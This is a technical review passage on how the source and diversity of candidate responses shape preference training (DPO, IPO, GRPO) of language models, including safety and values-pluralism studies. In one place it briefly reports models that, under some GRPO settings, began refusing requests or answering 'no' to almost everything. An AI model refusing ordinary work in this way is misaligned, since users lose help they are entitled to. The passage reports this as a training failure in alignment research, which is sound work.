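A likely reason is that picking the best of several responses leaves the language model unchanged, while PPO keeps moving it toward responses the reward model scores highly, even when those scores are wrong. Lambert cites this work in support of on-policy preference data. But the mismatched group combines different origins with different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the responses.

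Data also goes out of date as the model improves, because the model stops making its old mistakes and starts making new ones. Developers have long collected data in rounds for this reason. Lambert mentions 14 stages of collection for Meta's Llama 2 and several stages of training for early versions of Claude. In 2024 Tajwar and colleagues argued for training on the model's own responses in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*.

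However, judges can only choose among the responses they see. Suppose a model finds the right approach to a kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the developer samples eight responses to each problem. Fewer than 1% of these sets of eight will contain the right approach, but a person or a stronger model could supply it directly.

### What DPO learns about missing responses

Pan and colleagues give this objection a mathematical form in their theorem that DPO leaves the probability of a response unchanged if the data source could never have produced it. Their proof treats the log-ratio of each response as a separate number that training can adjust on its own. One small step of training then changes the log-ratio of response y as follows:

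change ∝ (frequency of y in the data) × (actual win rate of y − win rate the model predicts)

Both win rates are against the responses that appear alongside y. If y never appears, its frequency is zero, so its log-ratio doesn't change. Otherwise, its log-ratio rises only when the model's predicted win rate for y is lower than the actual one. Even an excellent response can lose probability if its predicted win rate is too high.

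The conclusion doesn't quite follow, even for a model that stores a separate score for every response, because probabilities must sum to one. Suppose responses A, B and C have probabilities of 5%, 90% and 5%, and the only comparison prefers A to B. Training might multiply A's probability by 2.7, divide B's by 2.7 and leave C's alone. After rescaling so that the total is one again, A has a probability of 26% and B 64%, while C has almost doubled to nearly 10% without being in the comparison.

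The shared parameters of a neural network add a much larger effect. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, for example, DPO taught a model to write far more section headings than any response in the data contained. DPO can evidently make responses missing from the data far more likely, so the theorem does not describe real models accurately.

Coverage still matters, because nothing in the data controls such changes. The headings data contained no example of too many headings, so the model could not learn from it where to stop. A new round of responses from the trained model would have been full of headings, and a judge could have rejected them. On-policy data therefore lets judges see where the last round of training extrapolated badly, a use that the theorem leaves out.

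### How new rounds improve coverage

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse how coverage changes during training. They describe each response by a list of numerical features, and let V(π) be the covariance of those features when model π writes the responses. The coverage of a target model by a sampling model is the smallest number C for which this holds in every direction of the feature space:

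V(target) ≤ C · V(sampler)

A low C means good coverage. With a single feature, C is the target's variance divided by the sampler's. Suppose the feature is whether a response asks a clarifying question, and the ideal model would ask one in half of its responses. In this invented example, the share of responses that ask one rises as training proceeds.

| Round | Responses that ask a question | Pairs in which only one response asks | C |
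|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 25 |
| 2 | 10% | 18% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 35% | 46% | 1.1 |

The model can learn when to ask only from pairs in which one response asks and the other doesn't. In the first round, 98% of the pairs the judge compares are useless for this purpose. Once the model has learned a little, its next responses form many more useful pairs. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

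They then compare how many comparisons each approach needs to bring the model's parameters within a distance ε of the target. R is the largest distance at which the model might start, and C is now the worst coverage by any model within that distance. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the numbers are:

- fixed samples from the starting model: at least C / ε²
- new samples in every round: the larger of R² / ε² and C · log(R / ε)

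If C is 10,000, R is 5 and ε is 0.1, the fixed dataset needs a million comparisons, and the repeated rounds need about 39,000. These figures only illustrate the scaling, since the constants are large.

The result doesn't resolve the objection about responses that a model never produces. Both approaches need roughly C comparisons before they learn anything reliable, and C is enormous if the starting model rarely shows the right behaviour. The bound for fixed data also applies to samples from the starting model. Kim and colleagues note that if the responses come from a different model, that model's coverage replaces C. So the theory supports using new data over old data, but outside responses could still beat the model's own in the first round.

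The proof makes strong assumptions. It treats the features as fixed, whereas a neural network learns its own. It also assumes that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, that training finds the best solution in every round, and that training can reach the target model. Kim and colleagues also design a sampler that avoids the dependence on C. Half of its data comes from the current model and half from a fixed set of instructions and responses, chosen before training to vary along every feature. In theory, two rounds are then enough. Their main experiments don't test this sampler, which requires knowing the features of every possible response.

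Those experiments do support collecting data in rounds. On a summarization task, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained for five rounds, with new responses each time, kept improving. A comparison model that made five passes over the first round's responses levelled off early and then got worse. Both datasets came from the model being trained, so the result is evidence against using stale data but doesn't show that data from other sources is worse.

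For general chat, they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback's instructions. Its win rate on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 was 32.0% before this training. Three passes over a fixed dataset raised it to 41.3%, while three on-policy rounds raised it successively to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4%. The on-policy model had no clear advantage in other abilities. It scored the same on MMLU, slightly better on school mathematics, and slightly worse on science questions and TruthfulQA.

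### When repeated rounds go wrong

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study the risks of letting a model supply its own data. They mainly analyse identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model, and report similar behaviour for DPO. With unlimited data, IPO's solution is:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(W(y) / β)

W(y) is the average win rate of y against responses drawn from the sampling distribution, so the source of the responses determines which responses y is compared against.

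Suppose response A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. If 80% of the sampled responses are C and the rest are split evenly between A and B, A's average win rate is 59% and B's is 81%, so IPO favours B even though A beats it. If A and B each make up 45% of the samples, A's average is 56% and B's is 50%, so IPO favours A. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever one response beats all others, there is a sampling distribution under which it ranks first. Their construction samples good responses more often, as a competent model would.

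Over several rounds, though, the model's preferences feed back into its training data. The settings λ and α control this loop, where λ is the share of responses from the current model and α measures how closely the reference model follows that model. The reference model stays frozen if α is 0, and the latest model replaces it every round if α is 1.

If preferences run in a circle, the model may never settle. For three responses that each beat the next with probability ½ + a, it keeps oscillating when:

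α² + a²λ² / (3β²) > 1

If each wins 70% of the time and all data is on-policy, training with a frozen reference model oscillates when β is below about 0.12. With α at 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.27, so training is unstable for more values of β. Taking half of the responses from a fixed outside source halves both thresholds.

If preferences follow a consistent order and the latest model replaces the reference model every round, the top response's advantages add up until it receives all the probability. A partly anchored reference model prevents this complete collapse, but the distribution still becomes more concentrated as λ / (β(1 − α)) grows. This may be harmless for a question with one right answer, but a model that should write varied stories would write the same story repeatedly.

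Chen and colleagues tested these predictions by simulation, without training any language models. They turned human ratings of four responses per prompt from NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset into tables of preference probabilities, and found the expected oscillation and collapse. They picked a random quality, such as helpfulness, for each comparison, which makes cycles easier to create. Even so, only 118 of the 5,042 tables they kept were cyclic, so collapse looks like the more common risk.

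Kim and colleagues saw a mild version of the reference-model problem in a real language model. They used REBEL, which trains a model to match differences in reward and uses the previous round's model as the reference. The model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate peaked at 43.8% after three rounds and fell to 42.9% after five. With a correction that subtracts the reward the model has already learned, the win rate kept rising, to 44.1%. Developers who collect on-policy data in rounds should therefore be cautious about also replacing the reference model each round.

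### Comparisons with outside responses

In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds of DPO, using either UltraFeedback's stored responses or the model's own in each round. The same preference model labelled all the pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| First round | Second round | Llama 3, 8B | Zephyr, 7B | Phi-2, 2.7B |
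|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Outside | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Outside | Outside | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Outside | Own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own | Outside | 36.4% | about 22% | 5.7% |
| Own | Own | 44.5% | about 19% | 5.6% |

Llama 3 always gained more from its own responses. Zephyr, which had gone through only SFT, gained more from outside responses at first. After a round of training on those, it gained more from its own, and training in this order gave its best result by far. Phi-2 hardly improved with either.

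Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by suggesting that a model goes through two stages. It first needs varied responses to learn what judges prefer, and later needs high-quality ones to refine its behaviour. This explanation could not predict which source would work better if developers had to try both to identify the model's stage. Sun and colleagues therefore propose testing whether the model's responses or those from the outside source are closer to the kind of text judges prefer.

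A simpler explanation is response quality. UltraFeedback's responses come from models available in 2023, and many were probably worse than what Llama 3 could write but better than what Zephyr could. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of using the model's own responses from the effect of using better ones.

Pan and colleagues tried to vary the quality of the chosen responses separately from whether responses came from the SFT model. They took one dataset with good chosen responses and one with poor ones, and replaced some pairs in each with pairs that included an SFT model response.

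| Chosen responses | Pairs with an own response | AlpacaEval 2 | School mathematics | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0% | 34.5% | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| | 10% | 39.4% | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| | 20% | 39.2% | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Poor | 0% | 25.8% | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| | 10% | 27.7% | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| | 20% | 27.4% | 79.6 | 56.2 |

With good chosen responses, changing about 4,200 of the 41,633 pairs to include the model's own responses added 4.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, and changing twice as many added no more. With poor chosen responses, the gain was 1.9 points, which may be too high because Pan and colleagues' figures for that dataset are inconsistent. The average reward they list is that of their medium-quality chosen responses, but the score without the model's own responses, 25.8%, matches their result for low-quality ones. If the dataset was actually the medium-quality one, that score should be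 26.7% and the gain would be 1 point.

The replacement also changed more than where the responses came from. According to the published algorithm, the model wrote eight responses and a reward model picked the best. If this response beat the original chosen response, it became the new chosen response and the original became the rejected one. Otherwise, the original stayed chosen and the new response became the rejected one. Either way, the algorithm dropped the old rejected response, so the new pair contained two fairly good responses. A fair control would insert the best of eight responses from another model. Without that control, the experiment shows that a few strong new responses can help a good dataset, but not that they had to come from the model being trained.

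### Safety training

The evidence for training a model on its own responses is strongest in safety training, although it depends on how one measures safety. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 instructions from a safety dataset. They sent each model 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and a rating of 5 counted as a successful attack. A cruder measure counts an attack as successful if the response contains no standard refusal phrase. The table averages their results over the six models.

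| Responses | Who or what picks the winner | Successful attacks, GPT-4o's ratings | Successful attacks, refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's preferred response and the model's own | Dataset's response always wins | 57% | 86% |
| GPT-4o's and the model's own | GPT-4o always wins | 54% | 77% |
| A larger model's and the model's own | Larger model always wins | 55% | 85% |
| Six similar-sized models, including the one in training | Reward model | 28% | 63% |
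| Eleven models, including the one in training | Reward model | 22% | 36% |
| The dataset's original pairs | People | 26% | 74% |
| The model's own only | Reward model | 14% | 54% |

By GPT-4o's ratings, training on only the model's own responses worked best for all six models. But most of the difference between the best and worst results comes from how the winner is picked. Replacing a fixed winner with one judged best among responses from eleven models lowers the attack rate by more than 30 points. Switching from that pool to the model's own responses lowers it by another 8. Wang and colleagues also describe a version that keeps GPT-4o's and the model's own responses but uses the reward model to choose between them. This version would separate the two effects, but their results tables don't include it.

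The ranking changes when models are scored by refusal phrases, with training on responses from the pool of eleven models working better than training on a model's own responses for five of the six models and equally well for the sixth. The models trained on their own responses probably often gave harmless answers without a stock refusal. GPT-4o's ratings are the better guide to harm, but a developer who wants clear refusals might prefer the pool.

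These results also limit the argument that a model should be trained on its own mistakes. The three versions with a fixed winner all took their rejected responses from the model itself, and they did worst. One likely reason is that the rejected responses included the model's own refusals, so training discouraged good behaviour along with bad. Another is the source-identity shortcut. When GPT-4o's responses were always chosen, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could tell chosen from rejected responses nearly perfectly. Matching the responses for length or for relevance to the request, or removing formatting marks, barely helped, so the shortcut must involve subtler features.

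On general tasks, where Wang and colleagues used UltraFeedback's instructions, average scores differed by at most 2 points for any model. But the five benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, which reveal little about how a model writes. The averages also don't show that outside responses helped on TruthfulQA, where the models trained to prefer GPT-4o's responses averaged 52%, compared with 46% for those trained on only their own.

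### When outside responses are worth the mismatch

Outside responses are worth using when they are clearly better than anything the model is likely to write. A developer can check this with little effort by sampling a few dozen responses to each of several hundred instructions and having a judge compare the best response to each instruction with an outside one. If the model's best responses are as good, the outside ones add little beyond a difference in style.

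The check may also show that different prompts in a dataset need responses from different sources. If the model refuses a dangerous request in half of its attempts, its own responses already give the judge a clear contrast. If it has never solved a certain kind of problem, the solutions have to come from somewhere else. SFT on those solutions is probably a better start than DPO, because SFT directly makes them more likely, while DPO can lower its loss without doing so. The model can then generate its own attempts for judges to compare.

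Zephyr's results also support using outside responses first and the model's own afterwards. Developers who mix the two in one dataset should let a judge pick the winner of each pair, as experiments by He and colleagues also suggest.

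## How similarity among candidate responses hides preferences

Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a response that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all four candidate responses are secular, a judge who wants a religious one can't show that preference by choosing among them. More instructions or more judges won't help as long as the candidates stay alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues use this example to introduce their large study of the problem, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026, first released in 2025).

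Three kinds of diversity are easy to confuse here:

- Candidate diversity is how much the responses to one instruction differ when a judge compares them.
- Judge diversity is how much the people who choose between them differ.
- Output diversity is how much a trained model's responses vary when it answers the same instruction many times.

A dataset can have both religious and secular judges but only secular candidate responses. Even a model trained on both kinds of response can still give every grieving user the same kind.

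### What 15,000 people chose

The study measures values on two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey.

- **Traditional or secular-rational:** Traditional values emphasize religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride. Secular-rational values emphasize reason and individual choice, and are more open to social change.
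- **Survival or self-expression:** Survival values emphasize economic and physical security, and tend to go with low trust and low tolerance. Self-expression values emphasize autonomy, equality, environmental protection and a say in public decisions.

Zhang and colleagues prepared 60 everyday instructions, such as requests for travel recommendations or productivity tips. About 70% of them came with responses that varied along one of these dimensions. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 instructions and picked a favourite from four responses to each: one from each end of a dimension, a balanced one, and a default response that a Llama model wrote without being asked to express any particular values. On each dimension, a secular-rational or self-expression choice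 scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0, and a person's score was the average.

Scores varied widely within each country but were similar across the five countries. The team then had 21 models respond to the same instructions, 20 times each, and used GPT-4o to compare each response with the balanced response. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people's scores were at least as high as the lowest model scores on both dimensions. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented responses.

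The 41% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Americans picked the default response 61% of the time, and the main analysis leaves those choices out. An American's score on each dimension is therefore based on only about three choices. Someone who picked at random among the other three responses would score at least 0.5 on both dimensions about 40% of the time. If the lowest model scores were close to 0.5, random choices alone could produce a figure close to 41%.

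Some of the variation is probably real. In an earlier, smaller study, about 200 people per country wrote the responses they would have preferred, and the same two dimensions stood out. But the 41% figure doesn't show how much of the variation in the main survey reflects stable values.

### Asking for four different answers

A judge usually sees at most four responses at once, so the result for sets of four is more important for preference data. Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses independently from one model at a time. Averaged over the models, only 15% of the sets included a traditional response, and 30% included a survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, didn't reliably produce more varied values.

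To address this, the team used negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They asked a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. This raised coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60%, and of survival values from 30% to 53%.

Negative correlation can't be the main reason for the increase in traditional responses. If 4% of a model's responses are traditional, a set of four independent samples will include at least one about 15% of the time (1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15). Distributing the same responses so that no set contains two would raise this to only 16%. If the rate varies between instructions, the maximum is still about 22%. For 60% of sets to include one, at least 15% of all responses must be traditional, so the request also made them much more common.

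This is what a developer wants, but it makes the result depend on how the model interprets "diverse values". Any values outside that interpretation will still be missing.

### Four training methods on PRISM's instructions

To test whether candidate diversity affects what a model can learn, Zhang and colleagues used instructions from PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which about 1,500 people talked with models, often about values or controversial subjects. They took the opening instructions of these conversations, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and prepared three versions of the candidates:

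- independent samples from one Llama model
- PRISM's original responses, sampled independently from 21 models (an older group than the 21 in the survey)
- four deliberately different responses from the same Llama model

A GPT-4o judge then chose the response that best expressed a target value. The team did this for each of the four values and trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The table shows how often the same judge rated the trained model above the original at expressing the target value, averaged over both model sizes and all four values. A rate of 50% means no change.

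| Training method | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, deliberately different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples in the prompt, no training | 50% | 52% | 60% |
| SFT | 51% | 55% | 69% |
| SFT, then DPO | 55% | 58% | 81% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 53% | 56% | 75% |

Using more models helps little if their responses all favour similar values. The deliberately different responses from one model beat the independent responses from 21 models in 31 of the 32 combinations of method, model and value. The only exception was using examples in the prompt to steer the smaller model towards survival values.

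Deliberately varying the candidates also helped with values that models already express, probably because independent candidates often differ little on those values. DPO towards self-expression values had a 91% win rate with varied candidates, but 62% when the candidates were the 21 models' responses.

The GRPO comparison is harder to interpret than the others. GRPO's reward depended on how each new response compared with a stored candidate. With independently sampled candidates, some models began refusing requests or answering "no" to almost everything. The team prevented this with a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model, often four times the strength used for the varied candidates. The stronger penalty could account for part of the difference. The DPO runs mostly kept this setting the same, so their results are better evidence.

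### What the judge of values can establish

The judge agreed with the labels on the survey's hand-picked responses 80 to 84% of the time for traditional or secular-rational values and 88 to 91% of the time for survival or self-expression values. On 120 hand-labelled pairs from the PRISM experiment, its accuracy was 85.8% and 78.3%, respectively.

The same judge chose the training responses and evaluated the trained models, so the experiment tests whether a model can learn that judge's idea of a value from a given set of candidates. This is a fair test of the candidates even if the judge makes mistakes, but it can't show whether people who hold the value would like the resulting model. For example, if the judge mistakes preachiness for tradition, training will make the model preachy and the judge will count that as success.

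The definitions are also a problem, because the judge's instructions describe survival values as both a concern with security and an ethnocentric outlook. Someone who wants practical advice about keeping a job may not share that outlook, but a win rate for "survival values" doesn't separate it from a concern with security.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the same sampling method to collect preferences from people for a dataset called Community Alignment. In each comparison, one person chose among four responses. The table compares this dataset with PRISM and HH-RLHF.

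| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People judging | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Instructions with at least ten judges | None | None | 2,582 |

The judges came from the same five countries as the survey participants. The team told them to follow their own opinions rather than a rubric, and they explained 44% of their choices in writing. At the start of each conversation, they saw three deliberately different responses and a default one. In later turns, all four were deliberately different.

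The judges didn't fully represent their countries. About 77% of the American judges had at least a college degree, and 69% of the Indian judges were men. All judges needed some English, even those who judged responses in Hindi or Portuguese. The team built a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education.

### Why varied judges are not enough either

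A model trained in the ordinary way can fail to learn differences between judges even when the dataset records them. Suppose a dataset has 900 comparisons from graduates and 100 from people without a degree, and the trained model favours the chosen response by an average margin of 2 on the graduates' comparisons and 0 on the others. The overall average is 1.8, which hides the model's failure to learn the smaller group's preferences. Weighting the two groups equally gives an average of 1.

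Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, found this pattern when they trained a small Llama model with DPO on PRISM and on the English part of Community Alignment. Education groups with fewer comparisons tended to have smaller margins. Their alternative to DPO treats β, which determines how strongly a difference in reward affects the predicted choice, as varying from one comparison to another:

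MixDPO loss = −log(average over β of σ(β · m))

Here m is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus the log-ratio of the rejected response, and training also learns the distribution of β. On PRISM, this raised the average that weights groups equally, while the ordinary average stayed about the same.

However, MixDPO models how strongly people prefer a response, not which response they prefer. If half of the judges want a religious response to grief and the other half want a secular one just as strongly, a single reward can only give the two responses equal scores. To give each user the preferred response, a model needs some information about that user. Community Alignment helps because it keeps each person's choices separate, with a median of 26 conversations per person.

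### Does preference training make outputs more alike?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended WildChat requests, and measured how similar the responses' embeddings were. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between responses from the same model was above 0.8, where identical texts score 1. The average similarity between responses from different models was also high, at 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

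*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) shows that these numbers exaggerate the problem. Two responses with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", typically have a similarity of about 0.7 because they answer the same request. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Responses to the same request in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so this effect doesn't explain all of the repetition. In new samples from 15 models, 80.5% of responses used the river metaphor. But people have compared time to a river for millennia, and neither study has a usable set of human responses for comparison.

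Neither study isolates the effect of preference training. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, come closer by comparing models at different stages of training. The table shows how many meaningfully different answers each model gave when given the same request repeatedly.

| Model | Before instruction training | After it | After further DPO for quality |
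|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| OLMo 3, 7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 |

The largest drop comes during instruction training, which includes both SFT and preference training, so preference training isn't necessarily the main cause. Some of the lost variety was worthless because the original models often failed to follow the request. The last column, which is more specific to preference training, shows that further DPO clearly reduced variety in Llama, reduced it slightly in OLMo and left it unchanged in Qwen.

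The factor exp(r/β) in the RLHF solution helps explain why narrowing can happen. Suppose the river and thief metaphors start out equally likely and β is 0.1. If the reward model scores the river 0.2 higher, the river becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the thief. An accidental preference too small for most people to notice can therefore dominate the model's outputs.

### Choosing pairs that preserve variety

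*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes DivPO, which changes which responses form a pair. DivPO samples many responses to an instruction and separates those with high rewards from those with low rewards. It then uses the rarest high-reward response as the chosen one and the most common low-reward response as the rejected one. Training uses the ordinary DPO loss.

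The team tested DivPO by asking a Llama model for 10,000 random characters, each with a first name, birthplace and occupation. Before training, an average of 24.1% of the values for each attribute were unique. When new responses were generated throughout training, DPO lowered this to 8.5% and DivPO raised it to 54.1%.

The percentages exaggerate DPO's harm to diversity because they count only outputs in the required format, which were just 46% of the original model's outputs. The original model produced about 1,100 unique values per attribute, compared with 850 after DPO with new responses. DPO on stored responses nearly doubled the number of unique values to about 2,000, even though its diversity percentage fell to 20.4%. DivPO clearly improved both measures, producing about 5,400 unique values.

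Samuel and colleagues found no such benefit when they tested DivPO on a wider range of requests. The number of different answers did not change for Qwen, and it fell by 6% for OLMo and 4% for Llama. They argue that instruction training may already have removed good alternatives from the candidates, in which case no selection method can bring them back.

Their own method, REDIPO, therefore adds responses from the base model, the version before instruction training. It has five steps:

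1. Sample 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the instruction-trained one.
2. Have the instruction-trained model rewrite the base model's responses in its own style, keeping their subject.
3. Remove unsafe responses and those with rewards well below the instruction-trained model's average.
4. Pair responses with similar rewards.
5. In each pair, choose the response that is less similar to its nearest neighbour among the candidates.

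REDIPO increased the number of different answers by 134% for Qwen, 33% for OLMo and 44% for Llama. OLMo lost nearly all of its gain when the team instead paired its filtered responses at random, which shows that the labels had to favour variety as well as the candidates being varied.

Reinforcement learning can also reward variety directly. A baseline method in *Creative Priming* (2026) multiplies each response's quality score by its diversity score, so an unusual but poor response gets a low reward.

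### Are more varied responses worse?

Aiming for variety can lower quality, to a degree that depends on how the method controls for quality. In a story-writing test, the loosest setting of DivPO gave 30% more unique words than DPO, but the average reward fell from 0.164 to 0.153. DDPO, which gives more weight to pairs with an unusual chosen response, lowered quality much more. Samuel and colleagues found that Qwen gave slightly more varied answers when trained with DDPO than with REDIPO, with 6.8 different answers compared with 5.9. But it scored 5.3 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, compared with 7.4 under REDIPO, and complied with 30% of harmful requests, compared with 7.5%.

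Matching the quality of the two responses lessens this drawback but doesn't always remove it. REDIPO lowered Llama's score for following precise instructions from 74.3% to 68.4%, though it slightly raised OLMo's. All three models complied with fewer harmful requests in the main experiment.

The Community Alignment survey is a more direct reason for caution about deliberately varied candidates. Random choice would have led people to pick the default response 25% of the time, but they picked it 35% of the time in India, 45% in Brazil, 51% in France, 53% in Italy and 61% in the United States. This may be partly because people often like the values that models express by default. But many may also have found the default response more natural, or not cared about values when asking for travel tips.

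A developer should therefore keep a default response in each set, as Zhang and colleagues did for the first turn. But if people usually prefer the default, the source-identity shortcut can return. Comparing two deliberately varied responses avoids this.

Varied candidates can also differ only superficially. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the request for a metaphor, such as asking for one that avoids clichés. The strongest rewording increased a measure of variety in each model's embeddings by 66%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. A developer who checks only embeddings could mistake new wording for new ideas.

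Asking for responses that reflect diverse values can produce more substantial differences. When a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", four independent responses from GPT-4o all agreed and asked what was on the user's mind. In the deliberately varied set, one response suggested spending five minutes on the task, and another said that life isn't all about productivity. A judge's choice between these two reveals a preference that a choice among the first four can't. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested the training benefit on only the two value dimensions, and that their evidence for the remedy is weaker than their evidence for the problem.

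### Reward models and varied preferences

Even with varied candidates, a reward model may favour the same kind of response for everyone. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested this with 1,097 sets of four responses that differ in qualities such as formality, length and technical detail. For each response, a language model wrote a request that this response should answer better than the other three. For example, one request is for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another is for an explanation to use in a workshop with teenagers. Each request also has two paraphrases.

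The best of 24 reward models preferred the right response in 70.0% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It ranked the right response first among all four only 49.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A Tülu 3 model trained with DPO did much worse when used as a reward model, scoring 55.4% and 31.1% on the same two measures. Some errors may come from unclear requests, since people checked only a fifth of the sets by hand.

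RMGAP tests style preferences that the user has stated, which should be easier to satisfy than unstated values. The grieving user's message doesn't mention religion, so even a perfect reward model couldn't tell from it alone which response the user would prefer.

To study preferences that the request leaves open, Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each response or pair of responses. Reward models' scores matched average human ratings less closely when people disagreed or when the responses were similar in quality. Part of this is a statistical effect, because correlations usually fall when ratings cover a narrower range. But a reward model that gives very different scores to responses people rate about equally will still push training towards one of them.
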